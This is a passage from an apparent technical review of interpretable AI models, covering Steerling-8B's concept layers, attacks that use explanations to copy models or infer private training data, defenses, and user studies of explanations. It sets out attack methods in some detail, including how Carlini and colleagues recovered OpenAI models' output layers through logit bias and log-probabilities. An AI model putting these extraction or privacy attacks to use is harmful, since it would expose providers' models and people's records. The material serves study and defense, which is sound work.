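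The developers' own test suggests that the residual is more than the "small correction term" that Guide Labs calls it on its software page. They trained a much smaller model with and without the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the model scored about 36% with it and about 31% without it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's improvement over guessing. The developers kept the residual because of this drop.

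They also compressed the table of discovered concepts to save memory. This made the table about 15 times smaller, but the concept share fell from about 0.90 to 0.80 in the small model.

After reading the announcement of *Steerling-8B*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong worried that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, where the contributions add up to the logit. But the worry is reasonable for the named concepts, since the model can carry the same information in the other two channels. Although training penalizes overlap between named and discovered concepts, the measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, its highest value at the end of any training stage.

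Earlier work on image classifiers suggests one way to shrink the unnamed part. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) treats the strict bottleneck as the special case in which the residual has size zero. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) moves toward that case by turning unknown residual vectors into named concepts one at a time. Guide Labs has begun to identify Steerling-8B's discovered concepts after training, and its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples that include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.

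### Whether a concept's name matches its effect

Each concept's embedding raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each embedding raises most and had Mistral Small rate how well they fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most tokens fit and 3 means that some fit but many are off-topic. The typical name is therefore roughly right, but many could still be wrong.

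The tokens whose logits a concept lowers are harder to interpret. When the developers subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that topic, words about publishing became less likely, but unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because the concept had been lowering their logits. The developers now subtract the concept only from tokens whose logits it raises. This stops the unwanted words but doesn't make the concept's name a better description of its negative contributions.

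They also tested whether adding a concept's direction makes the model write about that concept, which researchers call steering. Mistral Small scored texts for 72 randomly chosen concepts, from 0 to 2 on each measure:

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
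| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering produced more of the named concept than prompting did, which is good evidence that the names are accurate, but the text was worse. Before further training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the developers steered toward them. That training included examples of steering and rewarded the model for using words associated with the concept. The improvement shows that a model can learn to respond to its concept names, but not that it would do so without such training.

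Steering also differs from changing a contribution because it adds the direction inside the transformer, where later layers can transform it before it reaches the output head. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers an ordinary language model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. This can't happen in Steerling-8B's last step, where doubling an activation exactly doubles its contribution, but it could happen when someone steers the model from an earlier layer.

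### Other language models with concept layers

Most earlier designs handled narrower tasks with far fewer concepts than Steerling-8B. Gao and colleagues' survey and *CLMN* (2025), a paper on another concept-based language model, both report that strict bottlenecks often lower accuracy. One design in the survey adds an unnamed channel, as Steerling-8B does, but uses adversarial training to remove concept information from it. One network tries to detect the concepts in the channel while another learns to hide them.

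*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) computes concept scores at several layers instead of only before the output head. It multiplies each score by a gate, which can switch a concept off for one token and leave it available for others. The design is mainly for classifying text, and its version for generative models isn't intended for full open-ended writing.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses one network to compress a language model's activations into a few active concepts out of 32,768, and another to predict the following text from those concepts. The concepts can show what information the activations contain, but the original model doesn't use them, so deleting them wouldn't change its output.

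## Copying models and recovering data from released explanations

The numbers that help a user check a prediction can also help an outsider copy the model or learn about the people whose records it has handled. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen concern model extraction (building a copy of a model from its answers), nine concern membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data), and four concern model inversion (reconstructing a record or one of its hidden attributes). One study covers both extraction and membership inference.

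### What an explanation adds for an attacker

An attacker can often do some of this with predictions alone. Oksuz and colleagues therefore compare the same attack with and without the explanation, and call the difference marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

An attacker trying to copy a model or recover its data sees the model's predictions and possibly its explanations, has some background knowledge, and can send a fixed number of queries. One measure of the attack's success is how often the copied model agrees with the original. A fair test of how much the explanations help the attacker changes only the explanations and keeps everything else the same, including the attack, the background knowledge and the number of queries.

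Many studies that add explanations to an attack also change its algorithm or background data, so their results don't isolate the effect of the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues single out a 2022 study by Yan and colleagues as a cleaner comparison. Yan and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers on either predictions alone or predictions and explanations. The explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10 photographs.

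The attacker also needs a way to get the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues identify five, which would look like this at the lender from the first section:

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| The service releases it | A rival firm poses as an applicant and receives an explanation with its answer |
| The attacker derives it | The lender returns only probabilities, and the rival trains its own model on them and explains that |
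| Secondary disclosure | A thief obtains the report that the lender sent to someone else |
| Privileged access | An employee uses figures computed during training |
| A released global model | The lender publishes a simple model that approximates its real one |

If the lender stopped returning explanations, the rival could still derive its own from the probabilities, and the thief could still read old reports.

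### Gradients and model weights

A gradient lists how much the output changes for a small change in each input, so the gradient of the lender's logit is the model's weights, (2, −1), for every applicant. If a service returns the gradient of the probability p instead, the result is p × (1 − p) times the weights. Applicant A, whose p is 0.62, receives 0.235 × (2, −1) = (0.47, −0.235) and can divide by 0.235 to recover the weights. A can then calculate the bias from A's own input and probability.

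In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that an attacker can use gradients to recover a neural network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units, under mild conditions on the weights. The gradient stays constant until the input reaches a point where a unit switches on or off, and the jump in the gradient there reveals that unit's weights, apart from their sign. The number of gradients needed grows as h log h, however many input values the network takes. With predictions alone, the number of queries grows at least as fast as h times the number of input values, and a small image of a digit has 784 of them.

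They also trained a copy to match the original's predictions and gradients, a cruder method that works for any network.

| Original model | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one layer | 1 | 784 |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, same convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |

For the two larger networks tested, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the attacker didn't know the network's design and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. Both networks are small by current standards, so these results don't show how much gradients would help in copying a large modern classifier.

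An attacker without any suitable images benefits even more from gradients. When Milli and colleagues sent random noise to the digit classifier, ten queries with gradients gave a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 queries without them gave 71%. In *MEGEX* (2021), the attacker trains a second network to generate the queries. With 20 million queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for an earlier method that estimated the gradients from predictions. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the published version of *MEGEX* matched the earlier method's accuracy with 2.5 million queries, though even that many would be expensive and easy to notice on most services.

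Evidence is mixed on whether explanations that condense the gradient protect the model. SmoothGrad produces a cleaner picture by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients for an attacker. In the *MEGEX* experiments, SmoothGrad helped the attacker on two simpler image datasets but was less effective on CIFAR-10. The post-hoc methods LIME and SHAP gave explanations in terms of single pixels that were too uninformative to help an attack Oksuz and colleagues had developed earlier. The same attack did much better on tabular data, where it needed only 100 queries to copy a logistic classifier of breast tumors closely.

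### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that would have received a different label. Applicants may find it more useful than a list of contributions, because it shows them what to change. It also reveals where the model's decision changes, which someone copying the model wants to know.

Suppose the lender refuses applicant D, whose input is (0, 2) and whose logit is −1.5. The nearest point with a logit of zero is (0.6, 1.7), so the lender tells D that 0.6 more years in the job and 0.3 fewer missed payments would have been enough. The difference, (0.6, −0.3), is the weights (2, −1) multiplied by 0.3, because the shortest path to a straight boundary is at a right angle to it, as are the weights. Since (0.6, 1.7) lies on the boundary, D can also work out the bias, multiplied by the same 0.3. D can then work out the label of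 every other applicant, but not the probabilities.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proved that one counterfactual is enough to copy any linear classifier if the service measures distance in a smooth way, as here. If the service instead minimizes the sum of the absolute changes, D's counterfactual would be (0.75, 2), which alters only the feature with the larger weight and reveals little about the other. An attacker then needs up to one more query than there are features, or up to three for the lender. Robust counterfactuals, which keep a safety margin so that a slight change in D's circumstances wouldn't undo the approval, roughly double the number of queries needed.

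These proofs assume that the service finds the exact optimum and that features can take any value. But D's number of missed payments must be a whole number, and a counterfactual restricted to whole numbers would usually lie near the boundary instead of on it. Still, if a bank's counterfactuals were exact, someone could copy its 20-feature model with dozens of queries at most. Otto and colleagues point out that banks often use linear models because regulators want explainable decisions.

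For more complex models, the attacker trains a copy on the original records and their counterfactuals. Each record comes with a close neighbor that has the opposite label, so the attacker's data are balanced between the classes and concentrated around the boundary. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) was the first study of this attack. On census data, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only the distribution of each individual feature. Many services offer several different counterfactuals so that people can choose the most practical one. Aïvodji and colleagues note that this variety also gives an attacker more information about the boundary.

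The amount of leakage depends on how the service generates its counterfactuals. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) compared six generators on HELOC, a dataset of credit applications. After 100 queries, the better of two attacks produced copies that agreed with the original on 95% of test cases when the service returned the closest counterfactual, but only on 80% when it used a generator called C-CHVAE. Most of the generators place their counterfactuals further inside the approved region, so they mark the boundary less precisely. This helps protect the model, but applicants would have to change more than they need to.

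Oksuz and colleagues report that Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) used counterfactuals to recover decision trees and random forests exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method. As attacks need fewer queries, a service can rely less on unusually heavy use to detect them.

### The output layer of a production language model

Scores can reveal part of a model even without an explanation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer, called the output head, of two OpenAI models from the scores that the company's public service returned.

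The method relies on h, the list of numbers the output head receives, being much shorter than the vocabulary. In the earlier example of a language model choosing between "court" and "game", h had two numbers, the output weights were (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the logits were 3.5 and 1.5. If a third token had the weights (1, 0), its logit would be the average of the other two for every possible text, here 2.5. Someone who collected the three logits for many texts would notice that the third never varies independently of the other two, and could conclude that h has two numbers. The same pattern across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens reveals the length of h and, though not completely, the output weights. Different weights would give identical logits if h were changed to match.

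| OpenAI model | Length of h | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, two versions | withheld | $200 and $800 | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that the lengths were right. Carlini and colleagues chose not to recover the layer of the gpt-3.5-turbo models so that the weights would stay secret. They also deleted the data they collected.

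No service returned all the logits directly. OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of only the top few tokens, but it also let callers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. An outsider could combine the two features to work out the remaining logits. The team's account, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that it notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited queries that combine log-probabilities with logit bias, which makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic and other providers that had never offered logit bias were not vulnerable.

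The remedy would also affect developers who use logit bias for legitimate purposes, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the logits, but this would make the logits less useful to everyone. The original attack did little practical harm, because the output layer is a small part of a transformer and the approach can't recover the earlier layers, which are not linear. But the attack used two ordinary features of the companies' services to find the width of these models, which the companies had kept secret.

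### Membership in the training data

The fact that a record was in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a classifier only on records of its cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was used learns that the person had cancer.

Explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data because training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. The model is then confident about those records, and small changes to them hardly affect the output, so their gradients are small. The lender's model has only three parameters, too few to memorize its applicants as a large network can, but it shows the link between confidence and gradients. For applicant C, whose probability is 0.996, p × (1 − p) is only 0.004, so the gradient of the probability is about 58 times smaller than A's.

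Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) turned this into a simple test in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They computed the variance of the gradient's values and guessed that a record was in the training data if the variance was low. Half of the test records were in the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Better than guessing? |
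|---|---|---|---|
| Customer purchases | 100% | 75% | yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | yes |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 97% | 29% | no |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 53% | no |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | no |
| Census income | 85% | 85% | no |

The attack failed on the last two datasets, where the models did about as well on new records as on training records and retained little information about individual training records. The models trained on photographs had memorized a great deal of their training data, but the gradients varied so much from image to image that the variance wasn't a useful signal.

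These experiments also suggest that an explanation can leak almost no additional information. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the model's error on a record, which requires the true label and the predicted probabilities. If a service already returns all its probabilities, adding gradients may therefore increase the risk from this attack only slightly. Explanations add more risk when the service otherwise returns only a label.

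Shokri and colleagues' attack on training records did no better than guessing when it used SmoothGrad, although Milli and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad gave almost no protection against model extraction. Later attacks on training records succeeded with SmoothGrad by using the explanation differently. Liu and colleagues (2024) altered the pixels that an explanation ranked highest or lowest and recorded how the model's confidence fell.

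Average accuracy can hide the harm of such attacks. An attack that identifies 1% of the training records with near certainty and guesses on the rest looks almost harmless on average. Researchers therefore increasingly report the share of training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging only a small share of other records, called the false-positive rate. Oksuz and colleagues give these results for two attacks:

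| Attack | Data | False-positive rate | Training records found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023), using distance to the counterfactual | HELOC credit records | 1% | 5.13% |
| Liu and colleagues, using altered pixels | CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 2.2% to 3.7% |

Given 10,000 training records and 10,000 others, Liu and colleagues' attack would flag 220 to 370 of the training records and only 10 of the others, so nearly all of its flags would be correct. But if only 1,000 people on a list of 100,000 were in the training data, it would flag 22 to 37 people correctly and 99 wrongly. Part of the attack's success does not depend on explanations, since a version that altered regions of the image without using any explanation also did much better than older attacks.

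The counterfactual attack relies on training records lying further from the decision boundary than other records. It was close to guessing in several tests on census and diabetes data, so offering counterfactuals doesn't always put training records at much risk. The HELOC result used C-CHVAE, the generator that revealed the least about the model in the extraction test on HELOC. The two studies attacked different models, but counterfactuals that reveal little about a lender's model may not protect its past customers.

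Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) measured membership leakage from 15 post-hoc explanation methods on image classifiers in *DeepLeak*. With the methods' default settings, their attack extracted up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had reported, without using the predicted labels or probabilities. They link the leakage to properties such as an explanation's sparsity, how extreme its largest values are and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Earlier figures are therefore better read as measures of how well particular attacks worked than as upper limits on the risk.

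### Training records shown as explanations

Some explanations disclose training data directly. A prototype network displays patches of its training images, so a patient shown why the network flagged their scan may see part of another patient's scan. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, warns that explanations based on examples can breach privacy when they reveal real data points.

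Prototype networks limit this exposure. ProtoPNet chooses its 2,000 patches during training and shows the same ones to everybody, so a hospital could check them all beforehand and ask the patients concerned for consent. The risk is greater for the medical networks that display whole training cases.

Methods that pick examples separately for each prediction have no such limit. Shokri and colleagues studied one that explains a prediction by listing the training records that influenced it most. Training records often appeared in the explanations of their own predictions, which immediately confirms that they were in the training set. By choosing queries that earlier answers didn't cover, the researchers recovered almost the entire training set for data with many features. Records of people from minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

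### Reconstructing an input from its explanation

Releasing an explanation may also put the person whose case it explains at risk, because an explanation can contain much more information about an applicant than a prediction such as "will repay" does.

Shapley values show this clearly. Applicant A's were −2 and −1, each of which is a weight multiplied by the difference between A's value and the average (2 years in the job and 1 missed payment). Someone who knows the weights and the averages can calculate

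years in job = −2 / 2 + 2 = 1

missed payments = −1 / −1 + 1 = 2

which is A's exact input. Toma and Kikuchi (2024) proved that such exact recovery is possible for linear regression when the Shapley values are exact.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) carried out an approximate version of this attack against services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. As Oksuz and colleagues describe it, the attacker first submits inputs to learn how they relate to the explanations, then obtains another customer's report and uses that relationship to estimate the customer's inputs. The method recovered features more reliably when they were important to the decision, which the formula above helps to explain. If a feature's weight is 0.01 and the service rounds to one decimal, the report shows 0.0 for anyone within 5 units of the average.

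A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered to a prediction, so its layout reveals some of the original photograph's outlines. Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a network to reconstruct photographs from such maps and the model's predictions, and got closer to the originals than with predictions alone. They improved the reconstructions further by using several maps, each for a different class. They assumed that the attacker had obtained the maps through a data breach, through interception, or because the user had shared them.

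An attacker may want to learn only a single attribute of a person, such as race or sex. Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred such attributes more accurately from explanations than from predictions. This worked even when the model had never received the attribute, because other features vary with it. A lender's explanations may therefore reveal an applicant's race even if the lender leaves race out of its model.

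### Risks of outputs that are part of the model

Nearly all of this evidence concerns post-hoc explanations. Counterfactuals appear in eight of the 25 studies, and Shapley values and raw gradients in six each. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested only post-hoc methods. Oksuz and colleagues' table of the signals that attackers used doesn't include concept scores, attention weights or raw activations, but this may be because they are less popular as explanations rather than because they are safer. The distinction between post-hoc and built-in explanations hardly matters for linear models, because their gradients and contributions come straight from the weights that make the prediction. Arithmetic gives some idea of the risk for the other designs.

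If a concept bottleneck model with a linear head returns 112 concept scores and the logits, an outsider can solve for the head's 113 unknowns per class (112 weights and a bias) using 113 sufficiently varied photographs. Carlini and colleagues could recover OpenAI's output layer only up to a transformation because they never saw that layer's inputs, whereas here the user sees them as concept scores. The encoder, which costs the most to train, stays hidden, but each answer gives a copier 112 extra targets to train on, which Yan and colleagues' results suggest can help.

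Concept leakage can reveal private information. In the biopsy example, someone who obtained a report showing only the "high grade" score could infer from a value of 0.9, rather than 0.6, that the cancer had probably spread, although no concept mentions spread. Rounding the displayed score would prevent this. The model could still use the exact score internally and lose no accuracy, but users would no longer see the number it used for the prediction.

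Column masks can also reveal private values. In Oosterhuis and colleagues' smallest example, the model selects column 1 only for the record (1, 1) and selects no columns only for (0, 0). In both cases, a report that named the selected columns but hid every value would still disclose the whole record. TabNet's masks could leak values in the same way, though Oosterhuis and colleagues' results on held-out data suggest that masks that encode values like this may not be common.

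The explanation images from B-cos networks can resemble the original photograph so closely that anyone who intercepts one may be able to see what the photograph showed without using a reconstruction network.

The risk of releasing raw activations is harder to judge. The closest evidence comes from Grad-CAM, which computes a weighted sum of a layer's activation maps. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues' results show that explanations based on activations reveal more about an image than those based on gradients. A service that returned raw activations would release the maps that Grad-CAM combines, so it would probably leak at least as much. The activations that BERT can return for a sentence should probably have the same protection as the sentence.

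### Defenses and their costs

Developers can change an explanation before releasing it. Ben Hmida and colleagues clipped extreme values, masked some values and added noise in proportion to an explanation's sensitivity. This cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the usefulness of the explanations fell by at most 3.3% on average. The result covers only one kind of attack on image classifiers. In a study by Yan and colleagues, small changes to explanations did little against model extraction, altering the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 points.

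*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) compares three defenses, on four tabular datasets and with four post-hoc explanation methods, against Duddu and Boutet's attack on hidden attributes.

| Defense | Tests in which the attack got weaker | Largest fall in attack success | Largest rise in attack success | Largest loss of accuracy |
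|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on synthetic records | 48% | 9% | 27% | 12 points |
| Differentially private training | 44% | 37% | 18% | 37 points |
| Noise added to the explanations | 93% | 49% | under 4% | none |

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the model. Apart from a small correction, removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 148 at ε = 5. The 37-point loss of accuracy came at ε = 0.01, the strictest setting. As expected, this training did little here, because the attribute belongs to the person who asks for a prediction and the guarantee covers only the people in the training data. Differential privacy is better suited to preventing membership inference. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced their attack's success, but often made both the predictions and the explanations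 substantially worse.

Noise did best on every measure in the table, and Allana and colleagues found that it barely changed how faithful the explanations were by their metrics. But if the service draws new noise for every query, an attacker can reduce the noise to a tenth by requesting the same explanation 100 times and averaging the results. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers often test such defenses against attackers who don't adapt.

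Defenses can also fail because they cover only some of a service's outputs. MemGuard alters a model's probabilities to disrupt membership attacks but leaves the explanations unchanged. Liu and colleagues' attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it, where guessing would give 0.5.

A service can also return less information. The lender could tell applicant D only that missed payments counted against the application, without saying by how much. A rival would learn the sign of one weight, and a thief would learn only that D had missed some payments. But D would no longer know how much would have to change, and couldn't check the arithmetic. Oksuz and colleagues list a design by Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) meant to reduce this conflict. It gives logical explanations that remain faithful to an interpretable model while revealing less about its decision boundary.

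Query limits slow attacks that need thousands of queries. They do little when a few exact counterfactuals are enough, and an attacker can get around them by spreading queries over many accounts. Reports already sent need other protection, such as encryption, short retention periods and strict access limits. These measures protect applicants from thieves, but they don't stop a rival who receives each report legitimately as a customer.

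## Experiments in which people see a model's internals

Developers accept the risks of exposing internal quantities because they expect the quantities to help people make better decisions. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same predictions and showing the quantities to only some people. These experiments usually measure whether people can anticipate the model's output, follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

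### Apartment prices with visible or hidden coefficients

The largest test used a model as simple as the lender's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear model. One version of the model used two features:

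price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these coefficients and added six more, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

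In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model. The researchers invented the last apartment to make the model fail. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,516,000. The model would have priced the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000, and few buyers would pay $700,000 more for two extra bathrooms.

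The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average. The table shows how far apart the groups were, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction, two visible coefficients against all other groups with a model | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower |
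| Distance from the model's prediction on normal apartments, two visible coefficients against eight hidden ones | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Distance from the model's wrong price for the last apartment, visible coefficients against hidden ones | 0.19 lower | 0.34 lower |

People who saw two coefficients were much better at predicting the model's prices, but they didn't follow the model more closely on normal apartments. They should have, because the model was more accurate there than the people in any group. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model when its price was wrong (last row).

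A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms gave a similar result. It had sold for $649,000, and the two versions of the model predicted prices of about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People without a model came closest to the sale price, and those who saw coefficients did worse than those who saw only a prediction.

### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients kept people from noticing the odd number of bathrooms, an effect they call information overload. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at anticipating the model's predictions, deviated from them the most and made the largest errors on normal apartments. The researchers found this pattern only after looking at the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests.

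In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, visible coefficients made no significant difference to how well people corrected the model's mistakes. The experiment also measured how far people moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

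Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw two coefficients and people who saw none of the eight. Calling the model a "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

Judging first may have made people notice the bathrooms, but this experiment also dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. In the earlier experiments, people who saw two coefficients guessed that prediction well. For the odd apartments, they had therefore probably written down a price that was far too high just before giving their own estimate, and that price may have influenced their estimate.

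The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed both the guess and the early estimate. It used only the two-feature model and two odd apartments, the earlier one and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The table shows, again in standard deviations, how much closer people stayed to the model's wrong price when they could see the coefficients.

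| Apartment | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, three bathrooms | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 350 square feet, three bathrooms | 0.35 | 0.16 (not significant) |

The harm appeared even though nobody had guessed the model's prediction first, so guessing can't fully explain it. The warning removed most of the harm, which fits the idea that the coefficients had distracted people from the number of bathrooms. But people had only two coefficients and a constant to read, so distraction may not be the reason. Another possibility is that seeing a rule of $350,000 per bathroom makes a high price look justified. A warning would weaken that impression too, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

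The participants were laypeople predicting prices rather than classifying, and the evidence about large mistakes comes from only three unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts, other tasks and other models may give different results. The researchers could see from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that it would misprice. Coefficients may therefore help someone who has time to audit a model, even when they don't help a person judging one case after another.

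### Concepts that users can check and change

People can check a concept such as "striped chest" against the input more easily than a coefficient. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

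Each person received one of four levels of support. The first group had no help, and the second saw the model's label. The third saw the label and six concepts, each marked as detected or not. The fourth could also switch the concepts on and off and see whether the label changed.

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
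| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, people did better with any kind of support than with none, but adding concepts to the label gave no significant overall benefit. Concepts did help on emails that the model got wrong, where people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with only the label. The concepts apparently gave some people a reason to doubt a wrong label.

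In the bird study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help. The difference between seeing concepts and seeing only the label was again not significant. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited for this study, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed were in the group without help, so comparisons with that group are less certain.

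Changing the concepts went along with better answers for birds but not for emails:

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

The email concepts were vaguer than the bird concepts. Two of the researchers labeled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds but only 74% for the emails. If two researchers can't agree whether an email has an "operational tone", an ordinary user will struggle to correct the model on it.

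Leaving out the people who never changed a concept raised accuracy in the fourth bird group to 86%, significantly above the label-only group. The people who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think motivation can't fully explain the result, because leaving out such people in the email study brought no comparable gain. But extra effort may not improve accuracy when the concepts are vague, so motivation could still explain much of the difference.

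Neither study found a significant difference in overall trust between the groups with support. However, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to say that the model could outperform a novice. This could be reasonable, since they had looked more closely at a model that was wrong on a fifth of the items. Errors in the concepts may also make people reject correct labels. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people with fixed concepts tended to do this more often when more concepts were wrong, while people who could change the concepts did not.

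*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit from interventions. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 laypeople played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Showing the players concepts, such as the total value of their cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. But players who changed concepts were not significantly more accurate than players who didn't.

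The changes mostly made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's own labels. In the skin study, only 14 of 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighed the concepts differently from the people. Concept leakage may have contributed, since it can make a correct intervention ineffective or harmful. Bogani and colleagues reduced this risk by using only true concepts to train the part of the model that predicts the label.

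The study had just 13 players in each group, and only seven of the clinicians changed any concepts. Bogani and colleagues also criticize the Blackjack test for making players change yes-or-no concepts with a slider, because the values in between are hard to interpret.

### Clinicians and prototype explanations

Experts might make better use of internal quantities than laypeople, but the evidence is mixed. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage and saw a model's estimate in the second. In the third, they also saw the model's explanation, which compared parts of the scan with parts of training scans.

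| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and the explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The explanation's additional benefit was not statistically significant, and practice may account for some of it, because everyone completed the stages in the same order. Results also varied widely between clinicians. When the explanations were added, six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

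Nothing the researchers asked about beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions of AI, predicted which clinicians would benefit. Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more, but self-ratings may not be a reliable guide in other settings. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. Their ratings of the explanations didn't match how much the explanations influenced them. Showing a list of important features with the AI's suggestion had no more influence than showing the suggestion alone.

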